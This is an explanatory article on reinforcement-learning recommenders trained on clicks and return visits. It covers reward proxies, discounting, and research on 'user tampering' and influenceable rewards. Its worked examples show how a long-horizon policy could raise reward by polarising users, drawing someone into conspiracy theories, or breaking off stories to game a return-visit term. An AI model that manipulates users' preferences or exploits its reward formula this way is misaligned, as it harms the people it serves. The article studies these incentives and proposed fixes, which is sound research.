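# Reinforcement learning for user engagement: how rewards from clicks and retention lead to actions designers did not intend

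## How clicks and return visits become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds shifts toward the actions that bring the most total reward. Companies that run video sites, shops, news feeds and chatbots can use it to raise engagement, meaning the behaviour a service records (clicks, watch time, likes, replies, visits), and retention, meaning whether or how soon a person comes back. Because later rewards count as well as immediate ones, this training can favour actions that look wrong at the moment of choice, such as holding back a notification the user would have opened. Some of these actions are good for the user, but others may raise the reward by changing the user. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the fact that the records of clicks and visits can look much the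 same in both cases.

### From a pool of items to a feed

The usual setting is a recommender system, the software that picks and orders what a person sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic design that most large services share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate. Many services finally compare the top-scoring items with one another to keep the feed from becoming repetitive.

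Clicks enter the ranking at the scoring step, where the model predicts how likely the user is to click, like, share, comment on or keep watching each candidate. The ranking formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. One service might give a predicted comment five times the weight of a predicted click, while another might give it twice the weight. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), summarizing a workshop with people from seven large platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and that the field has no agreed method for finding the weights that would best keep people coming back. The service logs what each user does with the items and uses the log to train the next round of predictions.

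Nothing in this pipeline plans ahead. Each score concerns one item at one moment.

### The feed as a Markov decision process

To train a system that plans, an engineer has to describe the feed as a sequence of decisions, usually as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The running example here is FeedRec, a system that Zou, Song and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University and the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their 2019 paper, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, defines all five parts for FeedRec.

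The state is the information the system has at a given step. In FeedRec, this is the user's profile and the browsing sequence so far, which records each item, what the user did with it, and how long they stayed. The action is the next item to show. The transition is the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In a feed, the next state is uncertain because the user may click, skip, buy or leave. The reward is a number computed from the user's response. The discount factor, γ, is set between 0 and 1 and determines how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

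"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. FeedRec includes the whole browsing history in the state to approximate this condition, but that history doesn't directly record the user's preferences, beliefs, habits and mood (the user state). These also affect what happens next, and the system has to guess them from behaviour.

The total that the policy maximises has a name, the return. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, give the usual formula, which, counting from the present step, comes to

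G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a click now is worth 1, the same click ten steps later is worth 0.60, and after twenty steps it is worth 0.36. A reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 20 here. Engineers call this figure the effective horizon and use it to say that the policy takes about 20 steps into account. This is only a rule of thumb, since rewards after step 20 still carry more than a third of the total weight. At γ = 0 the horizon is a single step, and the policy is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the immediate reward.

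Changing the discount factor γ can change which item the system recommends, even when the user and the items stay the same. Suppose one item gets a click now and nothing afterwards, while another gets no click now but two clicks ten steps later. The immediate click is worth 1. The later clicks are worth 2 × 0.60 = 1.20 at γ = 0.95, so the system prefers the second item, but at γ = 0.90 they are worth only 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, so it prefers the first.

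What counts as a step also matters. A user can scroll past twenty items in a few minutes, but twenty daily visits take almost three weeks. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, argues that some of the most important traits of a user, such as overall satisfaction with the service, change very slowly, and that recommendations influence them over horizons of up to 10,000 or even 100,000 steps. A horizon of 10,000 steps needs γ = 0.9999. A feed trained item by item at γ = 0.95 gives practically no weight to effects that slow.

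### Click predictors, bandits and full reinforcement learning

A click predictor estimates the chance that a given user will click a given item. It learns from the log, and a separate rule turns its estimates into a ranking.

A bandit algorithm chooses an item, observes the reward, and updates its estimates. Occasionally it shows an item whose reward is uncertain, to improve those estimates. It still credits each choice only with that choice's own reward. Zou and colleagues object that bandit methods for recommendation assume a person's interests stay the same or change smoothly, which they think is false in an endless feed.

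Full reinforcement learning keeps an estimate of something larger, the expected return from showing item a in state s and choosing well from then on. The best achievable value of this quantity, written Q, satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of showing an item is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best the system can do from the user's next state (s′). Because of the second term, an item that leaves the user in a state where later items draw more clicks gets credit for those clicks. The equation has no term for how the user came to click more. Greater trust in the service, narrower tastes and a new habit all count in the same way, as higher later reward.

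Predictors and bandits can change people too, since the effects of a feed full of outrage don't depend on how the system was trained. But training that counts only the immediate response doesn't reward those effects, so they arise as by-products. Full reinforcement learning also counts later responses, so it can select for them.

In practice the boundary is less clear, because designers can include later outcomes in the reward itself. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a bandit whose true reward may take several weeks to arrive, so a model estimates it from early signs in the meantime. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary ranking model at Pinterest extra targets to predict, including the discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same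 session. The team chose this approach partly because full reinforcement learning is hard to run in production, where it needs a great deal of interaction data and must handle an enormous number of possible actions. Neither system solves the equation above, but both take account of outcomes beyond the next click. What the reward contains and how far ahead it reaches are therefore a better guide to what a system optimizes than the name of its method.

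Full reinforcement learning also has a data problem. An untrained policy would annoy real users, as Zou and colleagues point out, so developers mostly start from old logs. Learning from data that a different policy produced is called off-policy learning, the standard term, which Rawat (2026) uses in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. If the old policy never withheld notifications for a month, the log contains little evidence of what would happen, and the estimate for that action is an extrapolation.

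### The usual rewards and what they leave out

FeedRec's reward is a weighted sum of the number of clicks, how far the user scrolls, and a constant divided by the time until the next visit. Other services use watch time or explicit ratings such as a thumbs-up. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about but differs from it in its own way.

Clicks are plentiful and immediate, but rewarding them counts curiosity, irritation and accidents as approval. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that people click to find out more about an item, reply because it made them angry, or watch out of temptation. A headline that oversells its article gets clicks, but *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that disappointed readers may not trust such recommendations again. In Pinterest's data, Wang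 and colleagues found that users who enlarged an image for less than a second were more likely to end the session immediately than after a longer look, and these brief views were about as common as saves. Clicks on images were associated with more sustained later use under one way of scaling the data, but with less under another that adjusted for how much each person had been browsing.

Measuring watch time partly fixes this, since a viewer who feels cheated usually leaves. In 2012, YouTube moved from using clicks alone to using a mix of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues recount that the company reported fewer clicks at first but better retention in the long run. But time spent doesn't distinguish viewers who are absorbed from viewers who can't stop. It also varies for reasons unrelated to quality. Stray and colleagues observe that if older people read more slowly, a reward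 based on reading time will overstate how much they like what they read.

A thumbs-up is better evidence of value than a click, as Milli and colleagues argue. But it is much rarer, and a small share of users often produces most of the activity on a service, so a policy trained on thumbs-ups mostly learns what those users approve of. Its meaning can also be unclear. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys, who might like the awards, the artist or the dress. Chatbots can have the same button, but users there rate a whole reply when they read it, before they have acted on its advice.

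The time until return is the hardest of the four signals to learn from, though it seems to best reflect what users want, because coming back is a choice. Wang and colleagues describe return signals as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also on Pinterest, notes that an earlier session should get no credit if someone comes back for a completely different purpose. People also return for reasons other than having been well served. Stray and colleagues cite experiments by Allcott and co-workers in which a break from social media, or the option to set limits in advance, lowered people's later use. That suggests habit and weak self-control account for some of the visits.

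Retention is itself a proxy, and because it is slow to measure, companies build further proxies for it. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a ranking model at Netflix, gives more weight in training to the kinds of short-term engagement that historical data link to long-term outcomes. Wang and colleagues reason that deeper actions go with longer sessions, longer sessions with quicker returns, and quicker returns with retention. They acknowledge that these links are correlations. For instance, sessions longer than five minutes preceded a next visit about 2.2 hours sooner at the median, which could simply mean that keen users do more of everything. Wang and colleagues also did not measure whether returning users are better off.

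Stray and colleagues mention a more general hazard, often called Goodhart's law. A measure can track its target well until someone optimises it. Test scores, for example, become a worse measure of learning once teachers teach to the test. Similarly, a measure that correlates with its target in logs from the old policy may not do so under a new policy trained to increase that measure.

### Satisfaction, endorsement and life outcomes

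If behaviour is an imperfect guide, the obvious remedy is to look directly at the user's side, which includes at least three different things.

Services measure users' satisfaction at the time with short questions about a single item, such as whether a post was worth their time. Few people see these surveys, so companies train models to predict the answers everyone else would have given. The predictions are rough; one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with the real answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

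Another is endorsement on reflection, which is what a person would say after stepping back. In Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash* (2026), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein suggests asking, "On reflection, do I really want to buy what they're selling?" He means paying with time as well as with money. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) also names informed and deliberative preferences as a target for future recommenders. Satisfaction and endorsement are both stated preferences, meaning that people report them, but they can conflict. For example, someone may rate twelve videos highly late at night and wish the next morning that they had stopped after two.

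Life outcomes, such as mood, sleep, friendships and life satisfaction, are a separate measure. They are the closest to user wellbeing in the full sense of how well a person's life goes. A person can fully endorse an evening of videos and still sleep badly after it. Critics often fail to distinguish between these measures. Mark Williams, a neuroscientist at Macquarie University, says in The Standard's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) that platforms keep people online longer than they intended, often at the expense of sleep. Evidence that people stay online longer than they intended bears on endorsement, and would not establish that they lose sleep, which is a life outcome, or vice versa.

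Life outcomes are also the hardest of the three to detect in a company's ordinary tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect wellbeing enough to show up in a typical experiment, and the experiments companies use to decide whether to launch a feature usually run for one or two weeks. A null result from such a test is therefore weak evidence either for or against harm.

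### Three reasons to give up a click

Here, a non-intuitive action is one the policy takes even though some alternative would bring a higher immediate reward. Such an action might bring more reward overall for three distinct reasons.

A recommendation that gets fewer clicks now may increase engagement later by making the user more satisfied. Mladenov and colleagues built a simple model of this with two types of item, Chocolate and Kale. At any given level of satisfaction, Chocolate gets more immediate engagement. Each Kale item adds one to a running tally of good experiences, each Chocolate item subtracts one, and older items gradually count for less. The user's satisfaction rises with the tally along an S-shaped curve, and engagement with every item scales with satisfaction. A policy that maximizes immediate engagement serves only Chocolate. The best long-run policy serves Kale while satisfaction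 is low, which looks like a mistake when judged by immediate clicks.

Above a certain level of satisfaction, the same policy goes back to Chocolate. It raises satisfaction and then uses it up to get more engagement, because engagement is what the reward measures. This policy can be hard to learn because the long-run values of the two choices are close. When the researchers added noise to the satisfaction reading, the values learned in repeated training runs were barely distinguishable at most levels of satisfaction.

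A second possibility is that the action changes the user. A policy might keep showing someone a topic they rarely click because, after enough exposure, they come to like it, and people who like it are easier to keep engaged. Whether this increases total reward depends on how far ahead the policy counts rewards, how fast tastes change and how much more the changed user clicks. Such a change isn't necessarily bad. Mladenov and colleagues count the creation of new interests among the main promises of reinforcement learning for recommenders, and a person who discovers jazz this way may be grateful. But that gratitude comes after the change, so it doesn't reliably show whether the person would have agreed to it beforehand.

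An action may also exploit a flaw in the reward formula. FeedRec's term for return visits is a constant divided by the time away. If the constant is set so that a return after one day scores 1, a return after one hour scores 24. A hypothetical feed could exploit this by breaking off a story halfway. It would lose a click today, but the reader would come back within the hour to finish, and the total reward would rise even though the reader got the same story with an interruption.

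All three appear in a log as fewer clicks now and more visits later. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the reward, such as a survey, a measure of mood or sleep, or an experiment that changes one thing and observes the effect on the user rather than on the metric.

A surprising action is not necessarily harmful. An unintended action is one that raises the trained reward but that the designers did not foresee or would not approve, so the term includes unforeseen actions that they would welcome. Sending fewer notifications could be an example. Much harm is also predictable. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Anyone who had read the formula for a plain click predictor with no horizon would expect it to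 promote those posts.

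## Theory: why a longer horizon can make it pay to change the user

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a widely cited case that a recommender can gain by changing its users. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling AI, he considers a social media algorithm that maximises clicks. He writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to look for items the user already likes. The algorithm can then serve items the user is likely to click. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such algorithms.

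Russell claims both that changing people increases an algorithm's reward and that algorithms had already changed people by 2019. In the post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff (2021) accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people in this way, but doubts that the systems of the time were doing so. Settling that doubt takes experiments and field data, but we can work out whether changing people would increase reward mostly with arithmetic.

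The argument needs two refinements. A system that maximises clicks benefits from users who click reliably, not from predictability alone, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. The system must also give weight to later clicks.

### A worked example

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed of political posts. The following example is invented, but it uses the starting probabilities, ceiling and length from their simulation.

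A user clicks a post that agrees with their politics with probability 0.4 and an opposing post with probability 0.1. Each opposing post hardens the user's views, which multiplies the chance that they click later posts that agree with them by 1.1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. The reward is 1 per click. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this kind of hardening because studies by Christopher Bail and others suggest that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more polarised. They describe their version as greatly simplified.

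A myopic policy shows only agreeable posts, at 0.4 expected clicks each. Replacing one of them with an opposing post costs 0.3 clicks immediately. It also raises the chance of a click on agreeable posts from 0.4 to 0.44, so every later step brings an extra 0.04. If all clicks count equally, the swap pays when

0.04 × n > 0.3

where n is the number of steps remaining. That requires at least 8. If the feed never ends but later clicks are discounted, the condition becomes

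0.04 × γ/(1−γ) > 0.3

which holds when γ is above about 0.88. At γ = 0.8 the later clicks are worth only 0.16, so the policy keeps showing agreeable posts. At γ = 0.95 they are worth 0.76, more than twice the cost.

Over 30 steps with no discounting, the best plan is to begin with seven opposing posts. They multiply 0.4 by 1.1 seven times, which takes it past the ceiling, and the user then clicks each of the remaining 23 agreeable posts with probability 0.75. The total is

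7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95

expected clicks, against 30 × 0.4 = 12 for the myopic policy. Six opposing posts would give about 17.6, and an eighth would only lose clicks because the user is already at the ceiling.

This plan gets fewer clicks than the myopic policy at first. After ten posts it has earned 2.95 expected clicks to the myopic policy's 4, and it doesn't draw level until the thirteenth. By the end, the user is almost twice as likely to click posts from their own side and no more likely to click anything else. The reward contains no term for politics, but in this invented world polarising the user is the easiest way to get more clicks.

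### The path from recommendation to reward

The incentive in the example is easy to see because the numbers are given, but nobody knows those numbers for a real system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for identifying incentives that needs only a diagram of what affects what.

In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. In the recommendation example that Everitt and colleagues use, the square is the choice of posts, the circle is the user's opinion, and the diamond is clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because some posts are more attractive than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinion, which changes what the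 user clicks.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when influence over that variable is a means to more reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the formal condition, which in simplified notation is

E[U(Xₐ)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward under an optimal policy. U(Xₐ) is what the total reward would be if the variable X took the value it would have had under some other action a, with the agent's actual choices unchanged. The condition must hold for every optimal policy.

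We can apply this to the worked example by treating the whole 30-step plan as a single decision, which the framework allows. The plan earns 17.95 clicks. If the user saw the same posts in the same order but had the tastes they would have had under the myopic feed, which never change, the total would be 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9. Because the two totals differ, the system has a control incentive over the user's tastes. Compared with the myopic policy, the plan loses 2.1 clicks directly, on the seven opposing posts, and gains 8.05 through the changed tastes.

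Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. Such a chain runs from posts through opinion to clicks, so an engineer can spot the danger before training anything. But the test doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. If each opposing post multiplied the later click rate by 1.001 instead of 1.1, the diagram would be the same, and the formal incentive would still exist because a user with slightly hardened views would click slightly more. Yet showing seven opposing posts would reduce total clicks over 30 steps, and an optimal policy would never show them.

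Kasirzadeh and Evans extend the diagram over time. They start from a Markov decision process whose state records recent clicks but not the user's actual interests. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics next. So the diagram needs a hidden node for each user's actual interests, written θ, with an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests.

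Adding this node creates a new path from recommendation to reward. The recommendation changes the user's interests, those interests affect which later posts the user clicks, and the clicks bring reward. The discount factor determines how much weight this later reward gets, which is zero for a myopic policy.

### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They give two definitions of the term because a system that could gain from tampering may never learn to do it. User tampering overlaps with auto-induced distributional shift, a broader term for any change that a system's outputs cause in its users or inputs.

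User tampering is *learnable* if, at some step, the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests, meaning that it can influence them and that some such influence would raise its expected reward. In the worked example, tampering is learnable at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 0.8.

A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its trained policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system in the worked example exploits tampering because it shows an opposing post first, when without that effect it would show an agreeable one. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that a standard learning algorithm learned such a policy in their simulation. This comparison can be run directly only with simulated users, because a programmer can freeze their tastes.

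The definition of exploitation is also broader than the word suggests, because it covers policies that take their effects on the user into account even when this benefits the user. For example, a policy might avoid clickbait because users who see too much of it come to believe the feed is worthless. If recommendations couldn't change beliefs, the same training would have produced a policy that served the clickbait. The restrained policy therefore counts as exploiting user tampering, even though most users would prefer it.

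Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that changes its users is altering its environment, not tampering with its reward. Reward tampering means interfering with the function that scores the agent, as an agent would if it edited its own code so that each click counted as ten. Everitt and co-workers had suggested that social manipulation might also qualify, since a user's response decides whether a recommendation earns anything. But in a recommender, a click is worth 1 both before and after the user changes. The change affects the probability that a given post leads to a click, which belongs to the transition function, the part of the model that describes how the world responds to an action.

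Several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity they protect does not affect the states the agent later observes. That assumption fails in a recommender, where the hidden quantity is the user's taste and the observed state is a record of clicks, which depend on taste. If a designer removed this dependence, the system would have nothing to learn from.

### When the person's own standard changes

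If the scoring rule is intact and the user clicks more, and perhaps enjoys the feed more, it may be unclear what has gone wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) address this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by modelling the person's own evaluations, which they also call rewards, as changeable.

Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds one component to the usual states and actions. This is a set Θ of "cognitive states", which cover whatever affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule

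T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the world. The same event can then get a high score from one version of a person and a low score from another, and the model alone doesn't settle which score should count.

In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best by both sets of scores.

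Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained on clicks by reinforcement learning implicitly scores each step by the person's standard at that step, because that standard determines whether the person clicks. They call this objective the real-time reward. Over two steps, constant exposure yields −100 + 100 = 0, less than the 20 from leaving Bob alone. Over three steps, exposure yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30. At every horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximizes this objective turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way.

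They also prove a more general result for cases with two versions of a person and a single, irreversible change between them. If the highest long-run average reward after the change exceeds the highest average available without it by any fixed margin, then at a sufficiently long horizon every policy that is optimal for real-time reward makes the change. This is because changing the person sacrifices reward only once, while the gain recurs at every later step. In the feed example the averages are 0.75 and 0.4 clicks per step, so a long enough horizon would make up for far more than seven ignored posts at the start.

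The real-time objective treats the two Bobs' scores as amounts on a common scale, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues note is disputed by philosophers and economists. Without it, the scores can't show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, even if each score is right. Comparing the scores also gives each version of Bob a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could report −10,000 to prevent the change, and converted Bob could raise his own figure in response. Counting clicks requires the same assumption, because every click counts as 1 whichever version of the user makes it.

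An alternative is to let a different version of the person do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table shows the policy each favours in three of their examples. In the poet example, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he would be unhappy as a poet and would come to dislike it. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines earn more reward at first but then leave the user disillusioned. Bob, Derek and the clickbait user all start in their original state.

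| Objective | Whose standard scores each step | Conspiracy (Bob) | Poet (Derek) | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Expose him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Expose him | Push him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
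| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with no change to their natural development allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
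| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Scoring outcomes by the user's final preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, because the user's earlier objections don't count. In Bob's case, this scoring favours exposure even at a horizon of one step.

If the system scores outcomes by the user's initial preferences, it can't raise the score by changing them, but it can still go wrong in two ways. It pushes Derek into a career he will hate, because it keeps scoring by his youthful ambition after he has lost it. It can also lock people into their initial views. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he ever stopped believing them.

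The constrained objective and ParetoUD lead to acceptable choices in all three cases, but both are quite cautious. The constrained objective forbids any change to how the person would otherwise have developed, including helpful ones.

### From an incentive to a learned policy

A system has an incentive to change the user if doing so would increase its reward. It will act on that incentive only if training finds the higher-reward policy, and there are several reasons why training might not.

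The worked example assumes that the hardening is permanent, but it may not be. If the extra 0.04 instead loses more than about 13 per cent of its remaining size at each step, the extra clicks from one opposing post never add up to the 0.3 lost by showing it, even over an infinite horizon with no discounting. The theorem about long horizons likewise covers only a change that the person can't reverse. So how long a feed's effects on people last matters at least as much to the theory as how far ahead the system plans.

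Freitas-Groff expects that changing people is hard, and that noise and the larger gains from serving people's present tastes would swamp any benefit the algorithms of the time got from doing so. In the worked example, starting with a single opposing post raises the expected total over 30 steps from 12 to 12.86 clicks, while chance moves one user's total by about 2.7 in either direction. By a standard sample-size calculation, a comparison of the two feeds would need roughly 150 users in each group to detect the difference. If each opposing post multiplied the click rate by only 1.01, it would take more than 75 further steps to make up for the clicks it lost. Over 200 steps the gain would be half a click, and detecting it would take around 3,000 users per group, far fewer than large platforms have.

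Noise therefore offers little protection once someone has chosen which two feeds to compare. Finding the right two to compare is harder. Two kinds of post over 30 steps already allow about a billion sequences, and a real feed has many more kinds of item. The system must also learn that a post at step 1 contributed to a click at step 30. Even in the Chocolate and Kale model of Mladenov and colleagues, which had only two kinds of item, noise made the learned values of the two choices hard to tell apart.

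The system may also never have tried the policy, and old logs don't help much if the earlier feed never showed seven opposing posts in a row. Carroll and colleagues point out that when an influence takes N steps to carry out, a system that plans over fewer than N steps can't carry it out during training, however much reward it would bring.

These obstacles weaken Russell's historical claim more than his claim about incentives. The theory also doesn't explain all extreme content, since a myopic policy will promote polarising posts too if they get the most immediate clicks. Its distinctive prediction is that the system will show items that earn less reward now because they change the user in ways that increase reward later.

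People's behaviour can also change without their preferences changing. In Freitas-Groff's example, a recommender introduces someone to a new YouTube channel. The person may then click the follow-up videos, so the system is rewarded for introductions that lead to more viewing. But the viewer may want the same things as before and know one more place to find them. The worked example can't distinguish new preferences from new knowledge, because it records only a higher chance of a click.

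### The teacher's first lesson

Suppose the 30 steps are piano sessions. A beginner enjoys playing tunes 40 per cent of the time and practising scales 10 per cent of the time. Each session of scales multiplies the chance of enjoying later tunes by 1.1, until that chance reaches 75 per cent. A teacher who wants the pupil to enjoy as many sessions as possible should begin with seven sessions of scales and then switch to tunes, for an expected total of 17.95 enjoyable sessions. A teacher who considered only the current session would choose tunes every time, for an expected total of 12.

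This example uses the same numbers as the political feed, so all the formal results are the same. The teacher has an instrumental control incentive over the pupil's tastes. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definitions, user tampering is learnable, and the teacher exploits it. Yet few people would call the teacher's use of scales manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores the nudge at −100, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores nudges at 100. Apart from the names, her case has the same states, actions, transitions and scores as Bob's. An objective that uses only this structure must therefore treat the two cases alike, so it can't get Diana to exercise without also drawing Bob into conspiracy theories.

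One response is that the description is incomplete, and that a fuller model might include whether the person agreed to the process, understood it and could easily stop. The pupil signed up for lessons, knows what scales are for and can quit, while the reader of the political feed knows nothing about the plan. Carroll and colleagues accept that missing information is part of the problem, but doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people in practice. Their own model has no direct way for people to say how they want to be changed, as opposed to what they want at a given moment. Diana's case isn't obviously benign, since a trainer who overrides her wish to rest may be paternalistic.

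The objection doesn't remove the incentive, but it does mean that finding control incentives or user tampering isn't enough to establish harm. Judging harm also requires facts about consent and how the change happens, and a view of what is good for the person. That view is even harder to form when people's preferences are already inconsistent.

### Proposed replies

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon. In the worked example, any γ below about 0.88 removes the reason to show opposing posts. But a myopic system serves clickbait, as the table's clickbait column shows, because the user's later distrust doesn't affect its reward. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. Some kinds of influence increase total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed examples, changing the person first loses a lot of reward, and the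 reward afterwards starts high and falls by one unit at each step. The change increases total reward only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would create the incentive, and lengthening it to 20 would remove it.

A different approach keeps the long horizon but leaves the user's changed tastes out of the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues do this with path-specific objectives, which reward an action only for effects that don't pass through a protected part of the world. If the feed in the worked example scored its plans as though the user's tastes had stayed the same, the plan with seven opposing posts would score 9.9 clicks rather than 17.95. The myopic plan would then score higher, at 12, and the system would have no incentive to polarise the user.

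A system trained with Farquhar and colleagues' method could still polarise people by accident. They say the method is safe only if the protected part of the world is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think critically under influences from many directions. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful, so they define incentives more broadly. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person develop differently than they would have without the system, even if only as a side effect.

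A related proposal, which Kasirzadeh and Evans trace to Everitt and colleagues, is to build an explicit model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks that the model predicts, whatever the user does. The model soon goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, the system will go on showing them little of it. Updating the model from their clicks would solve that, but it would also once again reward the system for influencing them. To avoid this, the designer would have to separate changes that the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

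CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, describes a proposal from a UC Berkeley-led team that companies choose algorithms that more closely follow how a user's preferences would naturally evolve. This allows for people who change by themselves. But a feed always shows something, so it has no obvious equivalent of doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. People can also drift into habits and beliefs they would have been glad to avoid, and a system that only follows their preferences will not help them avoid these.

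Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest using separate models to represent the interests of users, content creators and society at large, since recommendations affect all three. Only the models for creators and society would optimize for long-term outcomes. The user's model would score each item by its immediate appeal, so no part of the system would be rewarded for changing the user to increase future engagement. They propose this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

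ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, allows influence under a strict condition. Every version of the person that the system could bring about must do at least as well, by its own standard, as it would have done without the system. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. A tutor whose lessons the pupil would welcome both before and after could pass. But a single objecting version rules out a policy, and in many settings the only policy left is to do nothing. This keeps the conspiracy theories away from Bob, but it may also prevent Diana's trainer from ever nudging her.

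## Theory: what clicks and return visits say about a user's interests

A feed can leave people worse off without changing what they want. Someone who has wanted to go to bed early all week may still watch videos until one in the morning, and the service will record a long session that looks successful.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps without meaning to. A kind host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it and make matters worse. The platform in their model likewise aims only to make users happy, but goes wrong because it infers what they want from their behaviour.

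### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and two selves share control. The reflective self gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it is still interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, it doesn't regain it during that session. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

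The impulsive self reacts only to the item just seen. With probability p, it makes the user continue to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after food that makes people want one more bite. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly anticipates how an average visit will go.

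A session therefore has two parts. The user is interested for an average of 1/(1−q) items and gains v̄ − W on each. Then comes a tail, averaging p/(1−p) items, in which she is no longer interested but still hooked, and loses W on each. If she visits, the expected session length T and net utility S are

T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

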